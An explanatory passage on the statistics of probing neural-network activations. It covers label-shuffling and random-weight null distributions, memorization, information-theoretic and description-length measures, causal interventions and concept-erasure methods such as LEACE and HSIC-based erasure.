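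Fine-tuned models can be less consistent. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) began with an explanation of how one fine-tuned model works, then retrained the model with three new seeds. Only one of the three retrained models replicated the finding under the rule set in advance, although several individual predictions held in all three.

The researcher also has to decide which population of networks the claim covers. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares methods of training known peculiarities into models by how easily interpretability tools can find them. The scores hardly changed when the training data came in a different order, but using a different base model sometimes changed the ranking of the methods, an effect that new seeds would not have revealed.

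### When the network has memorized the test labels

The argument for the label null requires that W not depend on the test labels. It fails if the network learned from the test statements together with their labels.

Suppose a researcher writes eight statements, labels a random four "yes" and the other four "no", and trains a network until it labels all eight correctly. One coordinate of the last layer is now positive for the four "yes" statements and negative for the rest. There are 70 ways to choose four statements out of eight, and only the real choice matches the signs perfectly, so shuffling the labels gives a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014.

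The test rejects independence, although the labels are unrelated to the statements. If the researcher writes eight new statements and labels them at random, the sign of the coordinate will match the label about half the time.

Here too, researchers must repeat every step that used the labels, starting with training the network. To get a valid reference distribution, they would shuffle the labels, train a new network on them, and then compute the statistic. The network could memorize any of the 70 labelings, so the match would be perfect every time and the p-value would be 1.

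Large networks can do the same with real data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained the image classifier Inception on them. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%.

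Holding out examples from the probe would not prevent a misleading result with this network. Suppose a linear probe learns the random labels from the last-layer activations of 1,600 of the network's training images and is scored on 400 others. The probe should come close to 100% accuracy, because the network's output layer is also a linear readout of these activations and classifies every training image correctly, including those 400. On images the network was not trained on, the probe would be right about 10% of the time.

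This problem may appear at some layers and not others. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) trained networks on random labels while randomly altering the images. The final part of the network fitted the random labels perfectly, but a nearest-neighbor classifier using the earlier embeddings still predicted the images' true classes far better than chance. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that memorization happens mainly in later layers.

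A probe can memorize labels that the network itself has not memorized. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a random label that played no part in training their image classifier. They then trained a single layer to predict these labels from the classifier's activations, and it correctly predicted about 70% of them on the same images it was trained on. This shows that the activations make individual images easy to tell apart. The network never received the random labels, so its activations can't contain them, and the layer's accuracy on held-out images would be at chance.

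A language model may have been trained on a public dataset of statements and answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) presents a method for detecting this contamination with probes and shuffled labels. The simplest precaution is to write new statements or use facts that became known only after training.

Having seen the statements without their labels is less harmful than having seen both. If the researcher assigns the labels at random after training, shuffling them stays exactly valid, whatever the network has memorized about the statements. With a real concept such as truth, a network may process familiar statements differently from new ones, so the result might not apply to new statements.

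### Replacing the weights instead of the labels

The random-weights null requires a different reference distribution. The researcher takes many networks with the same architecture but random weights, runs the same statements through each, and trains a new probe on each network's activations. The p-value formula is the same as before, but it uses these probes' accuracies in place of the shuffled ones.

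Shuffling labels breaks every link between a statement and its label. Random weights leave these links in place, so a probe of a random network can still use whatever the network passes on from the words. That can be a lot. Suppose a model assigns a random vector of 768 numbers to every word and represents a film review by the average of its words' vectors. A linear probe with weights w gives the review the score

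w · (average of the word vectors) = average of (w · word vector).

Each word thus contributes its own score. With 768 coordinates, a suitable w can give as many as 768 words any scores we choose, such as a high score for "wonderful" and a low one for "terrible". The probe can then recognize many positive reviews even if the model has learned nothing.

A researcher who uses this comparison must still score the probes on held-out examples. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the layer that learned 70% of the random labels from the trained network could not learn them from a network with random weights. If the probes were scored on the training images, their accuracy would therefore have been higher on the trained network than on the random networks, even though the labels were meaningless.

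### BERT and Pythia against random networks

Méloux and colleagues tried the random-weights comparison on three probing tasks. The November 2026 version of their paper uses 100 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. The first version used only 20, so no p-value could fall below 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and used a linear probe with 10-fold cross-validation to predict whether the sentiment was positive. The probe did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer could its performance be distinguished from that on the random networks, although the gap grew in the later layers.

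The part-of-speech probes used the activations of single tokens from 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, the only ones where it was significantly higher than in the random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained token embeddings at the model's input and randomized only the layers above them. A probe of the embeddings alone had an R² of 0.45. (The paper's first version gave 0.12, which did not fit its statement that random layers lowered R² to 0.38.) With random layers, R² fell to 0.38 at the last layer. Probes of the trained layers did slightly better than probes of the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

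That last figure is easy to misread because its unit is the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. If those networks score nearly the same, a small gain is many standard deviations. For instance, if the standard deviation were 0.004, a gain of 0.1 in R² would be 25 standard deviations.

In the sentiment result, probes on BERT's layers beat guessing, so the layers do contain information about sentiment. But the test did not show that training made that information easier to read. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech. Much of that information is already available from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers, so they focus on the trained model's gain over the random ones.

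Searching over layers needs a correction here as well. For BERT's 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction would take at least 239 random networks.

These comparisons also involve only one trained network. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares several trained networks with several random ones and measures how well their activations match recordings of brain activity. On one benchmark, networks trained on stories scored 0.057 higher than random networks and 0.053 higher than networks trained on code. The two gaps are nearly equal, but after correction for 12 tests, the p-value is 0.145 for the first and about 0.0000002 for the second. Judging from the 95% confidence intervals, the standard error of the first gap is about three times that of the second. None of the comparisons with random networks was significant after correction.

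### A shuffle that every concept passes

The label null is almost useless in one case from physics. A physics-informed neural network learns to solve a differential equation. It takes a position x and a time t and outputs the solution at that point, such as the temperature of a rod. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) investigated whether the hidden layers of such networks represent physical quantities, such as how steep the solution is. They recorded activations on a grid of 20,000 points, trained linear probes on 80% of them and tested the probes on the rest.

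For every quantity in the data, probes fit the real values better than values shuffled across the grid points, by more than five standard deviations. This is because the real values vary smoothly. Even a network with random weights turns position and time into 128 smooth functions, and a weighted sum of these can approximate many other smooth functions. No such sum can fit the shuffled values, because they jump from one point to the next.

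These rejections are correct, because the activation and the quantity are both functions of the same position and time, which makes them dependent. But that would be true of nearly any network and nearly any smooth quantity, so rejecting independence is not evidence about what this network has learned.

Patil and colleagues therefore used other networks as the reference. For each of the six equations used to develop the method, they took five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on the other five equations. A quantity passed if the probe's R² was above the 95th percentile for these null networks. With linear probes, 16 of the 25 quantities passed.

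| Equation | Quantity | R², trained on this equation | R², 95th percentile of null networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | Steepness | 0.850 | 0.425 |
| Burgers | Curvature | 0.862 | 0.620 |
| Burgers | Diffusion term | 0.657 | 0.072 |
| Burgers, new starting condition | Diffusion term | 0.991 | 0.149 |

The Burgers equation describes a wave that steepens into a shock, and its diffusion term smooths the shock out. The last row belongs to a set of three equations for which Patil and colleagues registered predictions before training the networks. All six terms they tested on these equations were easier to read than in the null networks.

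The method works poorly for the heat equation, because the solution is so smooth that probes reach an R² of about 1 on every network, trained or not. Even a network that solved the equation with an error of only 0.1% could hardly score higher than an untrained one. Training can also make a quantity harder for probes to read. The trained networks solved a version of the Burgers equation with a sharper shock poorly, and their R² for steepness was 0.537, compared with 0.815 for the null networks.

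The 95th-percentile rule does not quite give a test at the 0.05 level. With 20 null networks and the usual percentile interpolation, a value can exceed the 95th percentile even though one null network scores higher, which gives a p-value of 2/21, or 0.095. The null networks are also not independent, since 15 of the 20 come from just five equations. These problems make little difference to results as clear as those for the diffusion term, but they would matter in a close case.

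### Which reference answers which question

Each reference changes one part of the experiment and keeps the others.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Network and statements | Do this network's activations depend on the concept? |
| All weights | Statements, labels and architecture | Did training make the concept easier to read? |
| Weights above the embeddings | Statements, labels and trained embeddings | Do the trained layers add to what the embeddings provide? |
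| The task used in training | Statements, labels and architecture | Did training on this particular task matter? |
| The seed used in training | Statements, labels and training procedure | Would another run give the same result? |

A reference is useful only if it disturbs what the claim is about. Méloux and colleagues also suggest random rotations of the activations, which mix all the coordinates while preserving distances and angles. These suit claims about single coordinates, such as the claim that the 812th coordinate represents past tense. They can't test a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same predictions. The reference accuracy therefore always equals the real one.

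A single randomly initialized network can provide a baseline but not a null distribution. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether image models group pictures of written words by meaning. They used an untrained network to measure how much the words would group by appearance alone. On average, 18% of a noun's ten nearest neighbors belonged to its category in the untrained network, compared with 31% in DINOv3-7B, a model trained only on images. Their standard errors measure variation among words, not how much the 18% would change with another set of random weights.

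### Are random weights an arbitrary reference?

There is an argument for why every order of shuffled labels is equally likely under the null hypothesis. The random-weights null has no such justification, because nobody believes that a trained network is a random draw from the untrained ones. Its reference distribution also depends on how the researcher draws the weights. Networks like those of Patil and colleagues keep every hidden number between −1 and 1. Very large random weights push most of these numbers towards −1 or 1, while very small ones make the network almost linear, so a probe can find different information in the two cases.

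The choice is less arbitrary when the question is about training, since training starts from random weights. The natural reference is then the distribution that the starting weights were drawn from. For some models, the researcher can use the actual starting weights. Van der Wal and colleagues provide a version of their models saved before the first training step of every run, and they use probes of these versions as a reference. Comparing each run with its own starting point also removes differences between architectures and between sets of starting weights.

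Higher probe accuracy than on random networks is still weak evidence for some claims. If false statements contain "not" more often, and training makes that word easier to decode from the activations, a truth probe will score higher on the trained network than on random ones even if the trained network doesn't represent truth. Networks trained on another task, or saved partway through training, can provide a stricter comparison because they have already learned some general features of the input.

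This standard is too strict for other claims. Someone who wants to build a monitor that reads truth from a layer needs the layer to contain that information, but need not care whether random weights would also have preserved it. Méloux and colleagues accept that no single reference is right for every purpose, and ask researchers to state which alternative explanations their comparison rules out and which it leaves open.

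## Does rejecting independence show that the network represents the concept?

Rejecting independence shows that some function of the activation helps to predict the concept. This is the weakest of the four things that "the model represents truth" can mean. For a language model, we can often infer it without collecting data, because the text of a statement determines whether the statement is true, and the activation usually preserves the text. Showing that the concept is easy to read from the activation, or that the network uses it, requires other evidence.

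### Why dependence is often certain

Suppose the text X of a statement determines its label, and the layer gives every statement a different activation. Someone with unlimited computing power could then identify a statement from its activation and look up the label. Therefore, if the population contains both true and false statements, activations and truth must be dependent.

Information theory makes the argument more general. The entropy of a concept, H(C), is the uncertainty about it in bits, which is 1 for a balanced yes/no label. The mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the activation removes:

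I(C; A) = H(C) − H(C | A).

It is zero exactly when activations and concept are independent. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can add information about C, so for any function f,

I(C; f(X)) ≤ I(C; X).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use this inequality twice in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The network computes A from X, so A has at most as much information about the concept as X. If no two sentences share an activation, another function recovers X from A, so X has at most as much information as A. The two amounts are then equal, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT.

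They assumed that each sentence has unique activations, because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved this for standard language models, in which each position depends only on the words so far. If the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, before training and after any finite number of gradient steps. The proof requires smooth components, and the result can fail when numbers are rounded. However, in billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same activation.

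When a layer preserves its input, the activations are independent of a concept only if the text is independent of it. So the researcher in the running example could have tested the text of the 2,000 statements without running the model. The same reasoning applies to concepts that nobody would expect a model to represent, such as whether a statement has an even number of letters. The text determines this, so the activations depend on it too.

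A test may still fail to find a dependence that must exist. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of reconstructing prompts from activations, similarly treats the input as fully determined by the activations but hard to compute from them. Rejecting independence therefore adds a little to the theorem, because it shows that this classifier could learn some of the relationship from this many examples.

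### A small p-value can go with a tiny effect

Suppose a probe gets 51% of 100,000 balanced test examples right. The formula for the direct probe test gives z = 2 × 0.01 × √100,000 ≈ 6.3. The p-value is about one in 8 billion, even though the probe is only one percentage point more accurate than guessing. A much more accurate probe tested on fewer examples can have the same z.

| Accuracy | Test examples | z | Information in the probe's answer |
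|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100,000 | 6.3 | 0.0003 bits |
| 60% | 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 160 | 6.3 | 0.19 bits |

The last column assumes that the probe is equally accurate for both labels. It is out of a possible 1 bit.

The simplest effect size to report beside a p-value is held-out accuracy with a confidence interval, here 50.7% to 51.3%. For an unbalanced concept, the average of the two class accuracies or the AUC is better. After a CPC test, the researcher should report R along with its lowest expected value, which is 0.25 for a balanced yes/no concept.

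A probe that outputs probabilities also gives an effect size in bits. If q(c | a) is the probability that it assigns to a label, then

I(C; A) ≥ H(C) − the average of −log₂ q(c | a) over new examples.

For instance, a probe that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time has an average log loss of 0.88 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.12 bits about a balanced binary concept. Overconfidence lowers the estimate. If the same probe were always 99% confident, its average log loss would be 2 bits and the estimate would be −1 bit. For parts of speech in English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated an entropy of 3.61 bits, which fell to 0.23 bits with a neural network probe using BERT's activations. By this estimate, the activations carry 3.38 bits or more about parts of speech, about 94% of the total.

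None of these numbers measures how much of the activation relates to the concept. A probe could reach perfect accuracy using a single coordinate out of 4,096. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), which proposes reconstructing activations from known features instead of predicting features from activations, gives an example from the speech model wav2vec2. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean that the speaker shapes the activations more than the speech sound does.

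### The case for keeping linear probes

An independence test with a flexible classifier is meant to detect any relationship between the activations and the concept. It can reject independence whether a single coordinate gives the concept's value directly or only a large neural network can extract it. With enough data and a good enough classifier, every layer that preserves the information in its input would get the same score, so the scores could not show where in the network the concept becomes easy to read.

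Linear probes can measure how accessible information is in a network's activations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them this way and finds that the identity of the input token is easiest to read in the earliest layers. A linearly readable concept is also easy for the network itself to use, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the (rescaled) activation and can extract the concept in one step. A linear probe also has less capacity to work out the concept on its own. If the activations preserve the text, a large probe network could in principle learn to judge by itself whether the text is true.

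Pimentel and colleagues argue against preferring simple probes when the goal is to measure information. They recommend the most accurate probe available, because a less accurate one gives a looser lower bound. But they accept that ease of extraction is a separate question, and their results show why it matters. In six of eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was no higher for BERT's activations than for word vectors that ignore context, although in theory the activations contain at least as much. The probes could not extract all the information in the activations from the available data.

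*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because a method that ignores this trade-off is easy to game. A researcher can do this by reporting a linear and a nonlinear probe side by side.

### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on who is reading. They start from encrypted messages, which contain full information about an enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Let V be a family of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information is

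I_V(A → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | A),

where H_V(C | A) is the lowest average of −log₂ f(c | a) that any predictor f in V can achieve, and H_V(C) is the lowest average without access to the activation. If V contains every possible function, this is the ordinary mutual information. If activations and concept are independent, it is zero for every V.

In the example of two coordinates whose signs agree for true statements, the usable information is 1 bit for a nonlinear probe and 0 for a logistic regression. If the next layer stores the product of the two coordinates, the usable information for a logistic regression on that layer is 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. Computation can therefore create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information.

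Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, as long as the family is not too complex. To estimate usable information, the researcher trains a probe from the family and subtracts its average log loss on held-out examples from H(C), which is the same calculation as the earlier lower bound in bits. With logistic regression, the result can be low because the activations carry little information about the concept or because the information is not linear. Comparing it with a neural network's result helps to distinguish these cases.

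### Counting the effort of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by how much data or how complex a probe it takes to read the concept. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method, they proceed in blocks:

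1. Alice sends the first block without any prediction, at 1 bit per label for a yes/no concept.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next block. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label. The total number of bits is the description length.

Here is a made-up comparison of two layers for the 2,000 statements.

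| Statements sent | Training examples | Bits per label, layer 8 | Bits per label, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 801–2,000 | 800 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total bits | | 670 | 980 |

The final probes are equally good, but layer 8 needs fewer bits because its probe learned the concept from 100 examples. A second version of the method counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, so a probe with a complicated rule gets a longer description.

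Voita and Titov tried both versions on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every distinct word has a random tag. The table shows the online version's results for a neural network probe on ELMo, whose layer 0 contains word vectors without context.

| Layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, parts of speech | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
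| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real parts of speech, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of the designs, but the parts of speech had the shorter description length with all ten. The difference between a trained ELMo and one with random weights was also clearer in bits than in accuracy.

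The description length still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained, so it isn't a property of the activations alone. It also doesn't come with a p-value, although a researcher can get one by rerunning the whole procedure on shuffled labels.

### The concept, or something that goes with it

Even a large effect may come from a correlate, a feature that tends to occur with the concept. In the running example, this could be the word "not". Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far correlates alone can take a probe. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as "car" and "horse":

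1. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
2. They ran the probe on other images without the concept until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them.
3. They trained a second probe to recognize these 50 false positives, so it never saw an example of the concept.
4. They tested both probes on 100 new images with the concept and 100 without it.

The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%. A single probe with 74% accuracy on 200 images gives z = 6.8, so a direct probe test would decisively reject independence, even though the probe was trained on images without any horses or cars. The rejection would be correct, since activations do depend on whether the image contains a car. This is partly because images with cars usually contain roads, and visualizations suggested that the car probe responded to road and vegetation.

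The two probes' weights were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. The design explains some of the 0.62, because the first probe determined the second one's positive examples. A false positive can also share real parts of the concept. For example, a truck has wheels and shiny metal. A probe that detects them has learned something about cars, so the 74% doesn't measure only irrelevant background.

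Balancing a known correlate, such as the word "not", removes it as an explanation for the rejection. Unknown correlates could still explain it, and a smaller p-value doesn't make that any less likely.

### Information that the network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A comparison set of the same size had verbs in all tenses. After training, they used a probe to predict tense from the networks' representations of other sentences.

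For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless and 82.9% when it had varied. Much of the information about tense came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still nearly equal and above the 50% expected by chance. The results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

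In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of the letters a and b, and the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. A probe identified the strings containing a c with accuracy well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this information. The networks tested were small and predate the current generation of language models, but the data-processing argument suggests that large models will also keep irrelevant information.

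Researchers test whether a network uses information by intervening on its activations and observing the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with image models that count objects, replacing activations with ones from other images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

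Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, pushed activations along a linear probe's direction in six sizes of the language model Pythia at eight points in training. From the earliest checkpoint on, the probes read the relevant variable almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.99. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, pushing along the probe's direction changed the model's preference for the right answer no more than pushing along random directions did. About two exceptions would be expected by chance, and four of the five observed made the answer worse.

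### Deleting what the probe reads

If pushing activations along one direction doesn't change the network's output, the network may still use the information, because it may read it from another direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a common test has this flaw. Researchers often delete the probe's direction w from each activation h by computing h − (h · w)w, where w has length 1. If the network's performance hardly drops, they conclude that it doesn't need the concept. But suppose an activation stores the truth value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate, and so can the network.

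Jiang trained five types of small network on three tasks, with four random seeds each. The tasks were to track whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far (parity), to combine a sequence of permutations, and to count how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases.

Jiang therefore deleted directions one at a time, refitting the probe after each deletion, until no linear probe beat chance or the budget ran out. For comparison, Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows some of the results. A drop of 100% means performance fell to chance.

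| Network and task | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, parity | 66 of 128 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Mamba-2, permutations | 77 of 128 | 18% (17%) | 98% | 2% |
| Transformer, brackets | 100 of 128 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 of 768 | 54% (50%) | 71% | 2% |

For parity and permutations, deleting a single direction caused a drop of at most 4.9%, according to the main text. Deleting the larger sets caused drops of 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task. The contrast may be smaller than these figures suggest, because an appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the networks on parity. The bracket result in the table is harder to interpret because deleting 100 random directions also caused a large drop. With only 32 directions,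 the drop was 83%, compared with 4% for random directions.

These drops are good evidence that the networks relied on the deleted directions. It is less certain that the networks used those directions only for the probed quantity. A set of 66 directions can carry other information as well, and the random sets had the same number of directions but did not match how much the activations vary along them. The quantity also remained partly readable in most cases. Among the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the budget ran out.

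An independence test would have rejected in both Jiang's experiments and those of Ravichander and colleagues, because the probes did far better than chance. It would be surprising if Jiang's networks had not used the probed quantity, since they had been trained to output it, but Ravichander and colleagues' networks did not need the tense that the probes predicted. Even a quantity that a network was trained to output may be unnecessary at a particular layer. After 23 directions were deleted in one of Jiang's Mamba networks, a new probe predicted parity with 51% accuracy, but the network solved the task as well as before.

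## Does failing to reject show that the concept is absent?

Failing to reject independence shows only that a particular test, with a particular amount of data, did not find dependence. When this happens in the unmodified layers of a language model, the test has nearly always missed a dependence that exists, because the activations preserve the information in the text and the text usually determines the label.

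Absence is more plausible after researchers have edited the activations to remove a concept, which is called concept erasure. They do this to keep attributes such as gender or race out of later decisions, or to see how a model behaves without the concept. To show that the erasure worked, they need evidence that the concept is absent.

### Linear guardedness and full independence

Suppose the researcher in the running example wants to erase truth from the 2,000 activations. A modest goal is to defeat linear probes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, say that activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every convex loss, such as the log loss of logistic regression. They prove that it holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept:

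E[A | C = yes] = E[A | C = no].

One half of the proof shows that a linear predictor does no better than a constant if true and false statements have the same average activation. Replacing the predictor's outputs for each group with the group's average output can't raise a convex loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its output at the group's average activation, which is the same for both groups, so the replacement gives every statement the same output.

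The LEACE method makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Delete the direction that connects the average true activation with the average false one.
3. Undo the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit with this effect changes the activations less, measured by mean squared distance. In Jiang's example, an activation stores truth twice, as (y, y). Deleting a probe's direction can leave one copy intact. LEACE removes both copies because it deletes (1, 1), the direction along which the class averages differ.

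Full independence requires the whole distribution of activations to be the same for both labels. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every true statement, −1 for three quarters of false statements and +3 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so the coordinate linearly guards truth. Logistic regression with unlimited data therefore gives every statement the same score, even though the rule "true when the coordinate is 0" is always right.

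Even a linear rule can reach 87.5% accuracy here. Calling a statement true when its coordinate is above −½ is right for all the true statements and three quarters of the false ones. Linear guardedness allows this because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that equal averages don't force every linear score to have an AUC of ½. In this example, the coordinate's AUC is 0.75.

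He and colleagues also warn against checking LEACE on the data used to fit it. By construction, a logistic regression trained to its optimum on that data gives every example the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. This AUC is not evidence about new examples, and it would be 0.5 even if a nonlinear probe could read the concept perfectly.

### A test that failed 20 times out of 20

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham aim for full independence. They train an encoder that turns each activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept label, so the code doesn't need to contain the label. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC (the kernel-based measure of dependence) between the code and the label.

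They then tested whether the code was independent of the concept, using BERT's activations for two collections of tweets. The concept was the race of each tweet's author, which is inferred from dialect in both datasets. For each sample size, they drew 20 non-overlapping samples of held-out tweets, computed HSIC on each and compared it with HSIC for 500 shuffles of the labels. The table shows how many of the 20 tests rejected independence at the 0.05 level.

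| Dataset | Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION | Untouched BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-MENTION | Erased code | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | Untouched BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | Erased code | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Someone who stopped at 1,000 tweets would have seen 20 straight failures to reject independence on each dataset, although neither code was independent of race. If the DIAL-MENTION code had been independent, 13 or more rejections out of 20 would occur in fewer than one in a trillion studies. Simai and colleagues therefore conclude that the remaining dependence takes thousands of examples to detect, and do not claim that it is gone.

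The 20 failures to reject are weak evidence that the concept is absent. If each test had a 14% chance of rejecting, all 20 would still fail to reject about 5% of the time. The fact that the tests rejected every time on untouched BERT adds little, because it shows only that 1,000 tweets are enough to detect the original, strong dependence. Detecting a faint remaining dependence could take more.

Effect sizes better describe what the erasure achieved. HSIC on held-out tweets fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-MENTION and 67 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. These figures are cautious because they compare the upper end of a 90% interval for the code with the lower end for BERT. They can't be converted into bits, because HSIC with a fixed kernel does not determine mutual information, as Simai and colleagues prove. Multiplying every code by a tiny number would bring HSIC close to zero without losing any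 information, so Simai and colleagues fix the length of the codes before computing HSIC in training.

An HSIC test is probably also lenient here, because the encoder was trained to make HSIC small, which suppressed the kind of dependence the test measures.

### Different probes, different answers

Simai and colleagues also trained three types of nonlinear probe on the erased codes. Two of them, the support vector machine and the nearest-neighbor probe, classify an example by its similarity to training examples. The table gives each probe's accuracy in percent, with the frequency of the more common label as the baseline.

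| Probe | Gender, Bias in Bios | Race, DIAL-MENTION | Race, DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Neural network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbors | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On DIAL-MENTION, a researcher who used only the neural network probe would report that the code gives accuracy within 3 points of the baseline. The nearest-neighbor probe was 7 points above the baseline. Assuming that the probes and the HSIC tests used the same code, a direct test of the nearest-neighbor probe on 1,000 tweets would reject independence more than 99% of the time, while the HSIC test never rejected it with that many tweets. The probe has an advantage because it learns from separate training tweets, while the HSIC test uses only the sample.

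The DIAL-SENTIMENT column shows the reverse. No probe's accuracy was more than a point above the baseline, and the nearest-neighbor probe's was below it, yet HSIC rejected independence in half of the samples of 5,000. Because the labels are unbalanced, the average of the two class accuracies would have been more informative than overall accuracy.

The paper's main results come from a larger neural network and have their own selection effect. Simai and colleagues train each probe three times and keep the highest accuracy, which is a strict way to measure leakage. But they also train each eraser with five random seeds and report the one with the best balance of usefulness and leakage.

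Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, rely entirely on probes. Their method, Obliviator, also minimizes HSIC, but in many small rounds. After each round they train a neural network three times and a support vector machine with seven settings, and report the highest of the ten accuracies. They stop when this accuracy is close to the baseline. The best earlier method left it 12 to 14 points above the baseline in fine-tuned versions of BERT.

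One of their side experiments is a good argument for using several probes. They erased gender in a single round with a deeper encoder, and their neural network probes fell to chance accuracy. A support vector machine still predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. When they compressed the codes to fewer dimensions, the neural networks did as well as the support vector machine, so the information had been there and the networks had failed to learn it.

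A probe's accuracy can also change when the information in the activations stays the same. Simai and colleagues used MiMiC, an existing method that matches the averages and covariances of two groups, to steer activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B from toxic to non-toxic. New probes recognized toxicity in the steered activations with 71.3% accuracy. After the researchers exactly reversed the steering, new probes reached 84.9%. An invertible calculation can't add information, so the steered activations contained more information about toxicity than the first probes detected.

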